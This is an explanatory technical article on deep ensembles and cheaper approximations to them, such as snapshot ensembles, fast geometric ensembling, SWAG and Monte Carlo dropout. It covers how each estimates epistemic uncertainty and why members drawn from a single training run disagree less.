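# Cheap approximations to deep ensembles for uncertainty estimation in neural networks

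## What a deep ensemble measures and what it costs

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each label it was trained on. These probabilities should help a user decide when to rely on the answer, but they are not consistently reliable. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) describes an image classifier that misclassified two test photographs while reporting certainties of 83 and 88 per cent.

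A deep ensemble estimates uncertainty by training several networks of the same design from different random starting weights and comparing their outputs. The prediction is the average output of these networks, called members. If the members disagree on an input, the training data allowed more than one answer, and the spread of their outputs is a sign of uncertainty. Agreement presumably means that the data determined the answer.

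However, five networks take about five times as much computation as one. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have proposed many substitutes that need less, in which the members share weights, come from a single training run, or differ only in a small part at the end of the network. The members of these ensembles have more in common, so their predictions differ less. To judge how much disagreement remains, one first needs to know what disagreement measures in a full ensemble.

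### The method

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) gave the method its standard form. Most later work dates the paper to 2017, when it was published at NIPS. Ensembles were already an old idea, but people used them mainly to raise accuracy. Lakshminarayanan et al. proposed them as a way to estimate uncertainty, and as a simpler alternative to Bayesian neural networks, which learn a probability distribution over every weight and are awkward to train.

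A deep ensemble consists of K networks, where K = 5 is the paper's recommended default. Each network starts from its own random weights and trains separately on the whole training set, in its own random order, with a loss that rewards accurate probabilities, such as cross-entropy. For a new input, member k returns class probabilities pₖ, and the ensemble's prediction is their average, p̄ = (1/K) Σ pₖ. The original recipe also included optional adversarial training, which adds copies of the training examples, slightly perturbed to raise the loss. This helped on some datasets but not others, and later descriptions of deep ensembles generally leave it out.

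Lakshminarayanan and colleagues deliberately trained every member on all the data. The older method, bagging, trains each member on a random sample drawn with replacement, which contains only about 63 per cent of the distinct examples. Networks do better with more data, and the researchers found that bagging made their results worse. Random starting weights and random ordering of the data were enough to make the members differ, because training from different starting points tends to end in different solutions.

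### Two kinds of uncertainty

A person can be equally unsure about two questions for different reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, while epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model and could be reduced with more data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili would give each answer a probability of one half in both cases. The uncertainty about the word is epistemic because a dictionary would resolve it, whereas no amount of study would resolve the aleatoric uncertainty about the coin.

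The boundary between noise and missing information depends on how the problem is set up. Two classes that overlap on one feature may separate cleanly when a second is added, in which case the apparent noise was missing information. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) therefore treats the split as a modelling convention that depends on the choice of features and model class. Once that choice is fixed, the split is still useful. Someone deciding which examples to label next wants those the model could learn from, and would waste money labelling more examples whose outcomes are random.

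A single classifier's output captures only the first kind. It may be an even split between two labels, but it doesn't show how strongly the training data support that split. An ensemble can show this because it produces several estimates of the same probabilities.

### Splitting the total

In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) derived two ways to divide total uncertainty, one using entropy and the other using variance. They worked with Bayesian neural networks, but both methods also apply to an ensemble if its K members replace the distribution over weights.

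For classification the starting point is Shannon entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(c) ln p(c), summed over the classes c. It is zero when all the probability sits on one class and largest when the probabilities are equal; with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The entropy of the averaged prediction then divides exactly:

H(p̄) = (1/K) Σ H(pₖ) + MI

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right, the average entropy of the individual members, estimates the aleatoric part, which is the uncertainty that remains once a particular member is chosen. The remainder, the mutual information (MI), estimates the epistemic part. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, describes it as the mutual information between the predicted class and the index of the member. This is how much one would expect to learn about which member made a prediction by seeing a class drawn from that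 prediction, and it is zero if all members give the same probabilities. For equally weighted members, MI equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence of their K distributions, a standard measure of how much several distributions differ.

An example with two members and two classes shows why the average alone is not enough. Suppose the first member gives the classes probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and the second gives (0.1, 0.9). The average is (0.5, 0.5), with entropy ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Each member has an entropy of about 0.33 nats, so the mutual information is about 0.37 nats. More than half of the total uncertainty therefore comes from disagreement. Now suppose both members give (0.5, 0.5). The average and the total entropy are the same as before, but the average member entropy is also 0.69 nats, so the mutual information is zero. The first case corresponds to the Swahili question and the second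 to the coin.

Mutual information can be small even when members favour different labels. In a third pair, the members predict (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), and their mutual information is only about 0.02 nats. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) questions whether mutual information is the right measure of epistemic uncertainty. As Gillis and Trappenberg summarise the objection, members can make vague but distinct predictions, in which case the average member entropy and the total are both high and the difference between them stays small. Mutual information remains the usual choice, but some researchers respond to this problem by averaging a divergence over every pair of members instead. One such measure, which uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, responds more strongly to disagreement, but it has no upper limit, and one member that gives a class almost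 no probability can dominate it.

For regression, where the output is a number, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues have each network return a mean μₖ and a variance σₖ². The ensemble's mean μ̄ is the average of the μₖ, and its variance is

total variance = (1/K) Σ σₖ² + (1/K) Σ (μₖ − μ̄)²

The average of the members' variances is the aleatoric part, and the variance of their means is the epistemic part. If two members have means 2 and 4, each with variance 1, the total variance is 2, and half of it comes from disagreement. If both have mean 3 and variance 2, the total is the same but there is no disagreement. A common shortcut trains each member to output only a single number and treats the spread of those numbers as the whole uncertainty. In the paper's toy problem, with 20 noisy points from a cubic curve, this worked less well than learning the variances, which is unsurprising because the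 shortcut leaves out the aleatoric part. Reward models, which learn from human preferences to score outputs, also usually return only a single score, so an ensemble of them captures only the epistemic part.

There is some evidence that separating the epistemic part from total uncertainty is useful. Depeweg and colleagues selected examples to label over 150 rounds, once by total entropy and once by the epistemic part alone. On a problem whose noise varied with the input, selecting by the epistemic part gave a better test log-likelihood (−1.79 against −1.92), and on a simulated physical system the gap was wider (1.18 against 0.57). On a third problem, where the total and the epistemic part rose and fell together, there was almost no difference. The problems and the Bayesian networks were small, so the results support the separation itself more than any particular way of estimating it.

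### What the members' spread leaves out

All the members of a deep ensemble are trained on the same data, so their spread cannot directly measure how the prediction would change with a different training sample. That variation seems to be a large part of what "uncertainty that more data could reduce" means.

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, examined how serious the omission is. As a reference, they used the bootstrap, retraining on many randomly reweighted versions of the dataset and computing the mutual information across the resulting networks. They proved that this estimate approaches the Bayesian mutual information as the dataset grows. They divided the estimate into a part due to the reweighting of the data and a part due to the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples. A deep ensemble's mutual information has the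 same form as the seed part. In their classification experiments, the seed part was larger and the ensemble captured it, which would explain why ensembles work as well as they do while ignoring the reweighting part.

The proof assumes that the model is correctly specified and that the data could in principle determine its weights uniquely. A neural network does not meet the second condition, because swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the network's behaviour. The evidence is therefore mostly experimental, and it covers only the tasks that were tried.

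A deep ensemble also fails to capture doubt about whether its model class is the right one, and the bootstrap would not fix this. Hüllermeier and Waegeman treat this doubt as one part of epistemic uncertainty and doubt about which model in the class is best as the other. K networks of the same design can disagree only about the second. If the design or the data lead every network to make the same mistake, the networks will agree on a wrong prediction.

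### Measures of quality

Comparisons between ensembles and their substitutes rely mostly on four metrics. One is accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the label with the highest predicted probability is correct.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −ln p̄(true label) over the test set, and lower is better. A probability of 0.9 on the true label adds 0.11 to the sum and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident errors raise NLL sharply. NLL is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities. The Brier score, which uses squared errors, is also a proper scoring rule.

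Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. To compute expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts predictions into bins by their top probability, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. If a model makes 100 predictions at 80 per cent confidence and 70 are right, that bin has a gap of 0.10. ECE depends on how the bins are drawn, so small differences in ECE between two papers mean little.

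The fourth measure is how well uncertainty separates familiar inputs from out-of-distribution (OOD) ones, which are of a kind absent from the training data. Researchers typically train a network on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of objects and animals) and test it on a mix of CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Each input's uncertainty score is either the total entropy or the mutual information. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

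AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it need not fall when the scores shrink. Kirsch trained networks of increasing width on MNIST handwritten digits and found that the mutual information between members shrank as the networks grew, while accuracy held steady and AUROC improved slightly. He suggests that a wide network already averages over many internal predictions, so an ensemble of wide networks is in effect an ensemble of ensembles, though he allows that other explanations are possible. In explicit ensembles of ensembles, made by grouping 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10, disagreement between the groups also fell as the groups grew, but AUROC slowly got worse. A low mutual information is therefore hard to interpret on its own, and comparing its raw size across networks of different widths is risky.

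### Why good calibration is not enough

Accuracy, NLL and ECE depend on the members only through their averaged prediction p̄, so any two ensembles with the same p̄ get the same scores. Five copies of one well-calibrated network, for example, have the same ECE as the original, but their mutual information is zero on every input. No metric computed only from the average can distinguish the first two pairs in the example above, because both average to (0.5, 0.5).

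Predictions can also easily be calibrated but useless. A weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is well calibrated over the year but no help on any given day. Temperature scaling can improve a network's calibration with little computation. It divides the network's raw outputs by one constant, fitted on held-out data, before they are converted to probabilities. This often lowers ECE substantially on familiar data, but as Gillis and Trappenberg stress, it does not indicate where the model lacks knowledge, and the network can still be confidently wrong when the data change.

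*JUCAL* (2026), a calibration method for ensembles of classifiers, fits two constants, one mainly to adjust aleatoric uncertainty and the other mainly to adjust epistemic uncertainty. According to the paper, no method can adjust either kind of uncertainty in complete isolation.

Disagreement among ensemble members is useful only if it is high on inputs that the training data cover poorly and low elsewhere. Adding random noise to each member would create plenty of disagreement without this pattern. An AUROC computed from the mutual information tests for the pattern fairly directly, at least for the kinds of unfamiliar input included in the test.

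### Four separate costs

"K times the cost" runs together several bills that fall due at different moments and sometimes to different people.

Training compute is the total arithmetic spent on learning. Training the K networks in parallel takes less time but the same amount of arithmetic. Stored parameters are the weights kept on disk or sent to a device. A network of 100 million weights at four bytes each takes 400 megabytes, so five take two gigabytes. Memory in use is what the processor must hold while it works, including weights and intermediate results. Inference time is how long one prediction takes. Memory in use and inference time trade off against each other, because a machine can load the members one after another, which takes the memory of one network but K times as long, or run them all at once if it has enough hardware.

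Adding members also brings diminishing returns. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues report an error of 22.2 per cent and an NLL of 0.959 for one network. With five networks the figures fall to 19.1 per cent and 0.809, and with ten to 18.7 per cent and 0.789. The second five networks require as much computation as the first five but lower the error by only 0.4 percentage points and the NLL by 0.020.

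The families of approximations save different resources. Two of them build on dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off some of a network's units at each training step so that no unit relies too heavily on particular others. After training, the network ordinarily predicts with all its units on.

Others share a backbone, the large common part of a network, and give each member only a small output part (a head) or a LoRA adapter (a small trainable addition to frozen pretrained weights). The entries below are multiples of what a single network requires, assuming K predictions per input and all members held in memory. The training and inference entries mostly follow Gillis and Trappenberg's comparison, and the rest follow from what the members share.

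| Family | Training compute | Stored parameters | Memory in use | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | K | K | K | K |
| Checkpoints from one training run | about 1 | K | K | K |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | 1 | about 1 | K |
| Masksembles | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 | K |
| Several members inside one network | about 1 | just over 1 | over 1 if the input is copied K times | one pass, in some designs over K copies of the input |
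| Separate heads on a shared backbone | about 1 | just over 1 | just over 1 | about 1 |
| LoRA adapters on a shared backbone | one pretraining, K small fine-tuning runs | just over 1 | just over 1 | about K |

Which column matters depends on the user. A laboratory whose budget barely covers one training run will care about the first column, while a phone maker that trains once and ships millions of copies will care far more about the other three. The choice of column also affects what counts as a fair test. Gillis and Trappenberg recommend comparing methods at equal compute where possible, since an ensemble that beats a single network has usually had K times as much training.

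## Why members from one training run disagree less

Saving K versions of a network during one training run gives an ensemble of K members for about the training compute of one. But the members started from the same random weights and were a single network for much of the run, so they tend to share that run's errors, which shrinks the spread of their predictions.

### The arithmetic of correlation

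For a given input, each member outputs a number, such as the probability of "cat". That number would vary if someone repeated the whole procedure with new random seeds. We write v for its variance, which we take to be the same for every member, and r for the correlation between the numbers from any two members of one ensemble. Separately trained networks have r = 0 when the training data is held fixed.

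Two members with the same mean have an average squared difference of 2v(1 − r). The sample variance s² of K members, with the usual divisor of K − 1, is half the average squared difference over all pairs, so

E[s²] = v(1 − r)

With r = 0, the members' spread gives the right variance on average. With r = 0.9, it gives a tenth of that variance, so the reported standard deviation is about 0.32 times the true one. K does not appear in the formula, so adding members makes the estimate less noisy but does not reduce its bias.

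One can split each member's output into a part common to the whole run, with variance rv, and a part of its own, with variance (1 − r)v. Comparing members cancels the common part, but averaging them leaves it in place. The variance of the average is

v(r + (1 − r)/K)

If each member's prediction has variance v, the average of five independent members has variance 0.2v. If the members have a pairwise correlation of r = 0.9, the average of five has variance 0.92v, and the average of a thousand would still have variance just above 0.9v. The variance among the five correlated members is only about 0.1v, so it understates the 0.92v variance of their average.

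The same factor applies roughly to mutual information in classifiers. Jain and Bates derive a large-sample expansion in which mutual information is approximately ½ Σ Var[p(c)]/p(c), summed over the classes c. For the earlier pair of members with predictions (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), this gives 0.02 nats, which matches the exact value. If correlation multiplies the variance by 1 − r, it multiplies the mutual information by about the same factor, at least while the disagreement is small.

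Reduced disagreement is harmful when r varies between inputs, especially when members of one run stay close together on unfamiliar inputs, where their disagreement matters most. If r were the same on every input, one could correct the spread by multiplying it by a constant, and the ranking of inputs would not change.

### Snapshot ensembles

Networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss on a few training examples at a time. The learning rate sets the size of the steps. Researchers often picture the loss as the height of a landscape over the possible weights, with training as a descent into one of its many basins. A high learning rate lets the network move between basins, while a low rate lets it settle near the bottom of the nearest basin.

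Huang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Snapshot Ensembles*, made use of this by raising and lowering the learning rate several times in one run. They split T training steps into K equal cycles and set the learning rate at step t to

α(t) = (α₀/2) × [cos(π × mod(t − 1, ⌈T/K⌉) / ⌈T/K⌉) + 1]

Here α₀ is the highest learning rate and ⌈T/K⌉ is the cycle length, rounded up. In each cycle, the learning rate starts at α₀ and falls along a cosine curve almost to zero. By the end of the cycle, the network has settled into a minimum, and the procedure saves its weights as a checkpoint, called a snapshot. The rate then jumps back to α₀, which moves the network out of the minimum, and the next cycle begins. At test time, the ensemble averages the snapshots' predictions.

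Huang and colleagues trained a 100-layer network on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, for six cycles of 50 epochs (passes through the training data). The snapshot ensemble had an error of 17.41 per cent, compared with 19.25 per cent for a single network with the same training budget. Two controls help to explain the gain. When the researchers saved six evenly spaced checkpoints from a run with an ordinary learning rate schedule, the ensemble's error was 19.30 per cent, no better than the single network's. The late checkpoints were strongly correlated and seemed to lie in one minimum, while the early ones differed more but were too inaccurate to help. When the researchers instead reset the network to new random weights at the start of every cycle, they got six independent but undertrained networks, and the ensemble's error was 18.38 per cent.

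Snapshots therefore work well with a small training budget, because each cycle builds on the progress of the last. With a larger budget, networks trained from scratch eventually do better. Huang and colleagues also compared snapshots with networks that each had the full 300 epochs. For a 40-layer network on CIFAR-100, the snapshot ensemble from one training run performed about as well as two such networks, but well short of six. These comparisons cover only error rates, so they do not establish whether the snapshots' disagreement is a good measure of uncertainty.

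### Fast geometric ensembling

Snapshot ensembles rely on long cycles to move the network far from its previous minimum. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, found a reason to think that shorter moves might be enough. They trained pairs of networks from different random starts. Along the straight line in weight space between two networks with the same architecture, test error on CIFAR-10 rose to 90 per cent, the chance level for ten classes. But they could also train a path between the networks, with a single bend, along which loss and error stayed nearly constant.

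Networks at different points along such a path made different predictions. Garipov and colleagues paired the network at one end with others further along and measured the error of each two-member ensemble. Ensembling began to help about a tenth of the way along, and from about four tenths onwards the pair did as well as an ensemble of the two independently trained endpoints.

Fast geometric ensembling (FGE) applies this idea without computing a path. It trains a network normally for about 80 per cent of the budget, then switches to cycles of two to four epochs. In each cycle the learning rate falls linearly from a high value to a low one, then rises again. FGE saves the weights when the rate is lowest, halfway through the cycle. For one 164-layer network, successive saved copies were about 7 units apart in weight space, compared with about 40 for snapshots.

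The numbers below are this network's error rates on CIFAR-100, in per cent. One budget is the compute needed to train a single network. For larger budgets, Garipov and colleagues repeated each method from new random starts and pooled all the saved networks.

| Method | One budget | Two budgets | Three budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent networks | 21.5 | 19.04 | 18.59 |
| Snapshot ensemble | 20.9 | 19.28 | 18.91 |
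| Fast geometric ensembling | 20.2 | 18.67 | 18.21 |

The table equalises only training compute. With one budget, the first row is a single network, while FGE averages six networks and so takes six times as long to make a prediction. FGE is also not always more accurate. On CIFAR-10 with three budgets, its error was 3.98 per cent, compared with 3.77 per cent for the independent networks.

Garipov and colleagues also found that two independent networks predicted different labels on 19.97 per cent of the CIFAR-100 test images, and two networks from one FGE run on 14.57 per cent. The FGE networks therefore disagreed nearly three quarters as often as the independent ones, which is more than one might expect from such small steps. However, the count covers only the top label on familiar images, so it does not measure disagreement on unfamiliar ones.

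### SWAG and MultiSWAG

A snapshot or FGE ensemble can have only as many members as there are saved checkpoints. Stochastic weight averaging–Gaussian (SWAG) removes this limit by fitting a probability distribution to the checkpoints and drawing new members from it (Maddox et al., *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, 2019).

After ordinary training, SWAG continues SGD with a constant, fairly high learning rate, so the weights keep moving instead of settling. It records the weights θₜ after each of T further epochs and uses their average, θ̄ = (1/T) Σ θₜ, as the centre of a Gaussian distribution. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) notes that single checkpoints often lie towards the edge of a basin. Averaging them gives a more central point that tends to predict better on new data.

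A Gaussian also needs a covariance, which describes how far the weights vary and which of them vary together. A full covariance matrix is out of the question, since a network with a million weights would need a trillion entries. SWAG combines two cheaper estimates. The diagonal estimate, Σ_diag, holds the variance of each weight separately and ignores any connection between weights. The low-rank estimate uses the last R checkpoints. If D is the matrix whose columns are their deviations from the average, then

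Σ_low-rank = DDᵀ/(R − 1)

SWAG draws members from a Gaussian with mean θ̄ and covariance ½(Σ_diag + Σ_low-rank), runs the input through each sampled network, and averages the predictions. The low-rank term captures joint movements of the weights, but only in the few directions in which the run recently moved.

*Bayesian Pseudo Posterior Mechanism for Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2025) uses SWAG and traces the method's justification to an earlier theoretical result. SGD with a constant learning rate behaves like a random process that settles into a stable distribution, so its path can serve as a rough sample of plausible weights. In practice, the path stays near one solution. SWAG mainly reduces training computation. Storing the average, the variances and R deviations takes as much space as R + 2 networks, and prediction still needs one pass per sampled member.

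MultiSWAG, which Wilson and Izmailov proposed in 2020, repeats SWAG from several random starts. *Visualizing the Diversity of Representations Learned by Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) describes it as a deep ensemble of SWAG models. Each run has its own mean and covariance, and the members come from all the resulting Gaussians. This restores the differences between runs and adds variation within each, but training J runs takes at least J times as much compute as training one. MultiSWAG is better understood as a way to get more from a deep ensemble than as a replacement that needs less compute. In their survey, Gillis and Trappenberg judge that methods which cover several basins consistently give the strongest uncertainty estimates.

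### Sampling around one solution or starting again

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, tested directly whether independent starts produce more varied predictions than sampling around one solution. They trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with test accuracies of 64, 71 and 90 per cent. They also trained the most accurate of these designs on CIFAR-100 and a larger network on ImageNet. Around each trained solution they then generated further networks in four ways:

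- moving the weights different distances in random directions;
- applying dropout to the trained network at various rates;
- drawing each weight separately from a Gaussian fitted to recent training steps, much as in the diagonal part of SWAG;
- drawing the weights from a low-rank Gaussian built from the main directions in which they had recently moved.

Checkpoints from one training run mostly agreed with each other. Networks sampled around a run's solution made predictions close to that solution's, even when their weights had moved far from it. Their predictions never overlapped with those of a run from a different random start.

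Disagreement alone is a poor basis for comparison because damaging a network can make it disagree more. Fort and colleagues therefore plotted each network's disagreement with a reference solution against the network's accuracy. They measured disagreement as the fraction of test images on which the network and the reference predicted different labels, and divided it by the network's error rate because a network with more errors can disagree more.

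They also worked out two limiting curves. Let a* be the reference network's accuracy, a the other network's accuracy and C the number of classes. If the second network's predictions are just the reference's labels with random changes, the fraction of differing labels is

d = (C − 1)(a* − a) / (Ca* − 1)

Disagreement of this kind has to be paid for in accuracy, and when a = a* it is zero. At the other extreme, the two networks' mistakes are unrelated, and the fraction is

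d = (1 − a*)a + (1 − a)a* + (1 − a*)(1 − a)(C − 2)/(C − 1)

For two networks with 90 per cent accuracy on ten classes, this comes to about 19 per cent of the images.

All four sampling methods gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and diversity than independent training. The sampled networks lost accuracy as they became more diverse, while the independently trained networks were both accurate and diverse, though still short of the upper limit. The gap was wider on harder datasets and with more powerful networks, so the result is unlikely to be an artifact of the two weak CIFAR-10 networks.

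Fort and colleagues then used a Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare five members at a time on the unfamiliar house numbers of SVHN. Their formula, as written, sums over the five members instead of averaging, so the values would be five times the mutual information defined earlier, but the ratios between methods are the same.

| Source of the five members | Divergence on SVHN | Share of the independent value |
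|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | 0.384 | 100% |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 | 40% |
| Checkpoints within one run | 0.153 | 40% |
| Low-rank Gaussian | 0.087 | 23% |
| Diagonal Gaussian | 0.034 | 9% |

Read loosely as 1 − r, these shares imply a correlation of about 0.6 for the checkpoints and about 0.9 for the diagonal Gaussian. The shares also vary with the input. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and other corruptions, the gap between independent runs and sampled networks widened as the corruption became stronger. No single constant could therefore restore the missing disagreement, and the shortfall is greatest on the most corrupted images, where a user would most want a warning.

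Fort and colleagues varied the starting weights and the order of the examples separately. Both changes produced different predictions, but changing the starting weights had the larger effect. This fits with Jain and Bates' finding that randomness in training accounted for most of the epistemic uncertainty in their experiments. Members from one run share the starting weights, so they seem to lose the larger source of that randomness. Reward models fine-tuned from one pretrained network have a similar problem, which a later section discusses.

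Combining independent runs with sampling inside each run still did better than either alone in Fort and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Most of the benefit came from the independent runs. This supports the idea behind MultiSWAG, although the sampling methods they tried were simpler than full SWAG.

### How far the result extends

All the networks in these experiments were convolutional image classifiers trained from random weights, so the experiments don't cover transformers, language models or networks fine-tuned from a pretrained backbone. They also didn't test snapshot ensembles or FGE directly, and Fort and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the points with a cyclical learning rate, as FGE does, could bring further benefits.

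Their closest test of that possibility used a Bayesian sampling method that also raises and lowers its learning rate in cycles, to try to visit several basins in one run. They trained an 18-layer network for three cycles of 50 epochs and compared the cycles with independently trained networks. The cycles did well in absolute terms, but the independent networks were significantly more diverse on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A cyclical schedule thus recovers only some of the missing diversity, which agrees with the figures from Garipov and colleagues.

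Methods that train the members to differ pose a stronger challenge. *Learning Neural Network Subspaces* (2021) trains a line or higher-dimensional region of weights at once, with a penalty that keeps its corner points apart. An ensemble of two networks from opposite ends of such a line can beat a standard ensemble on ImageNet, even when neither network is more accurate than an ordinary one. In another of the paper's comparisons, an ensemble of the two endpoints was more accurate than one of six snapshots or six SWAG samples.

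Members joined by a straight line of low loss can therefore make usefully different predictions. Fort and colleagues showed only that sampling around a solution not trained for diversity does not find such members. However, the counterexample concerns accuracy, and an ensemble may become more accurate without its members disagreeing more where they should on unfamiliar inputs.

### Ensembles of ensembles

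Members can also disagree too little because each of them is already an average. Kirsch calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse and proves it for explicit ensembles.

Suppose we train K groups of M independent networks, average the predictions within each group, and measure the disagreement between the K averages. As M grows, the law of large numbers pushes every average towards the same limit, the expected prediction over all possible training runs. Once the averages are the same, knowing which group made a prediction gives no information about the label, so the mutual information between group and label is zero. The variance formula with r = 0 gives each group's average a variance of v/M, so doubling M roughly halves the disagreement between groups.

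The individual networks disagree as much as ever. The chain rule of mutual information divides their total disagreement exactly:

MI(all networks) = MI(between groups) + average MI(within groups)

If two of four networks predict (0.9, 0.1) and the other two predict (0.1, 0.9), their total mutual information is about 0.37 nats however they are grouped. If each group contains two identical networks, the group averages differ and all 0.37 nats lie between the groups. If each group contains one network of each kind, both averages are (0.5, 0.5) and all the disagreement lies within the groups, so comparing the averages doesn't detect it. As M grows, the within-group term approaches the total and the between-group term approaches zero.

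The same rule applies to the methods above if each training run counts as a group. SWAG measures only the disagreement within one run, a deep ensemble only the disagreement between runs, and MultiSWAG both.

Kirsch illustrated the collapse with a regression problem with only four training points, taken from a noisy sine curve. He formed ten groups of small networks and increased the size of each group from 1 to 64. As the groups grew, they disagreed less across the whole input range, even far from any data, where there was no good reason for confidence. Ensembles of random forests, which are themselves averages of decision trees, behaved the same way, so the effect is not specific to neural networks.

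For the CIFAR-10 experiment, Kirsch divided 24 networks into groups in seven ways, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. (The networks are small Wide-ResNet-28-1s according to the text and appendix, but ResNet-50s according to a figure caption.) As the groups grew, mutual information on SVHN concentrated at smaller values. Kirsch considers the accompanying fall in AUROC modest but large enough to separate the best methods from simple baselines. Some of the fall may have another cause. Because the total is fixed at 24 networks, larger groups also mean fewer groups, and two group averages give a much noisier measure of disagreement than 24. The regression experiment avoids this problem because it always has ten groups.

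### Wide networks as hidden ensembles

The proof covers only explicit ensembles. Kirsch suggests that a wide network is itself a hidden ensemble and that this is why wider members disagree less, but this remains a hypothesis.

His MNIST experiment used networks with two hidden layers, which had 64 and 32 units at the smallest size and 128 times as many at the largest. He trained ten networks of each width and tested them on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images not used in training.

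| Measure | Narrowest | Widest |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on MNIST | 98% | 98.5% |
| Mean mutual information on MNIST | 0.0397 | 0.00956 |
| Mean mutual information on Fashion-MNIST | 0.228 | 0.110 |
| AUROC using mutual information | 0.824 | 0.848 |

From the narrowest networks to the widest, disagreement fell by a factor of about four on the digits but only two on the clothing. On average, the clothing images had about six times the mutual information of the digits in the narrowest networks and more than eleven times in the widest, which probably explains how detection could improve slightly while disagreement shrank. But a fixed threshold chosen on small networks could let many unfamiliar inputs through on larger ones. For example, 0.15 nats is below the average for clothing in the narrowest networks and above it in the widest.

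Kirsch notes that Fellaji and Pennerath, who reported the shrinking disagreement in 2024, found that detection became significantly worse as similar networks trained on CIFAR-10 got wider.

Neural tangent kernel theory, which describes how networks train as their width goes to infinity, offers some theoretical support for the hypothesis. Under suitable conditions, infinitely wide networks from different random starts end up computing the same function, so the members of an ensemble would not disagree at all. Otherwise, a network's random starting function can still affect the trained one, even at infinite width. Kirsch himself calls the connection speculative.

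### Recovering members from one network

If a wide network contains an ensemble, it might be possible to extract the members. Kirsch tried this on one of the wide MNIST networks, with layers 64 times the base width. He kept its trained weights fixed and learned ten sets of masks. Each set selects some rows and columns of every weight matrix, which defines a smaller network inside the large one. The objective rewarded masks that kept the training loss low and differed from one another.

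The ten sub-models came from a single training run, yet they had nearly as much mutual information as ten separately trained networks of the full width, and their AUROC approached that of an ensemble of narrower networks. This suggests that the loss of diversity is partly due to how one draws the members. But the objective rewarded differences between the masks, so finding different sub-models does not prove that the original network was averaging over them. The practical gain is also doubtful, because when Kirsch used total entropy as the score, the sub-models together detected unfamiliar images less well than the plain output of the original network.

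For large pretrained image models, Kirsch used a simpler method with no further training. Many of these models process an image as a grid of tiles and average over the tiles just before the final prediction. He removed the averaging to get separate predictions for different parts of the image, and treated these predictions as ensemble members. He tested whether their disagreement could identify the images the model was likely to get wrong. With three ResNet-type models, the largest ensembles generally identified these images better than the original model's entropy did, as judged by accuracy and NLL, but their calibration was worse. Temperature scaling helped the original model most and removed much of the ensembles' advantage. With a transformer-based model, ordinary mutual information worked poorly, and he had to weight the members by the size of their outputs.

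Kirsch describes these results as mixed but promising. They are harder to interpret than the mask experiment because the same weights process every tile. Predictions for two tiles may differ because one tile contains the dog and the other only grass, rather than because two networks learned different things from the same data.

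## Monte Carlo dropout

Kirsch had to learn the masks that selected smaller networks from a large one, but dropout draws its masks at random. Each mask is a list of zeros and ones that marks which units of a layer are off or on. A layer of D units has 2ᴰ possible masks, each defining a different network built from the same weights. Monte Carlo dropout treats a random sample of these networks as an ensemble. If a network already uses dropout, the method needs no further training or extra storage.

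### The procedure

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed training a network with dropout as usual and leaving dropout on at test time. The same input goes through the network K times with fresh random masks, which gives K different outputs fₖ. Their mean f̄ is the prediction, and their spread estimates the epistemic uncertainty. For regression, Gal and Ghahramani add a constant for the noise in the data:

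total variance = 1/τ + (1/K) Σ (fₖ − f̄)²

Here τ is the precision, the inverse of the noise variance. For classification, one can compute the average probabilities and the mutual information from the K outputs, as for any other ensemble. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw smooth plots, but ten gave a reasonable estimate.

In one demonstration, they trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, then asked for predictions well beyond the data. With dropout off, the network gave a nonsensical value and no indication that it was unreliable. With dropout on, the average prediction was no better, but the outputs were widely spread. This spread kept growing with distance from the data in networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise, but stayed bounded in networks of tanh units, whose output levels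 off.

They also compared the method with two earlier Bayesian methods on ten regression datasets, and it had the best likelihood on all of them. On the Boston housing data, its NLL was 2.46, compared with 2.57 and 2.90 for the earlier methods. However, the same network with a drop rate of zero had an NLL of 2.59, so the random masks improved it by only 0.13. Much of the score seems to come from the constant noise term, which they tuned on held-out data.

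### The Bayesian reading

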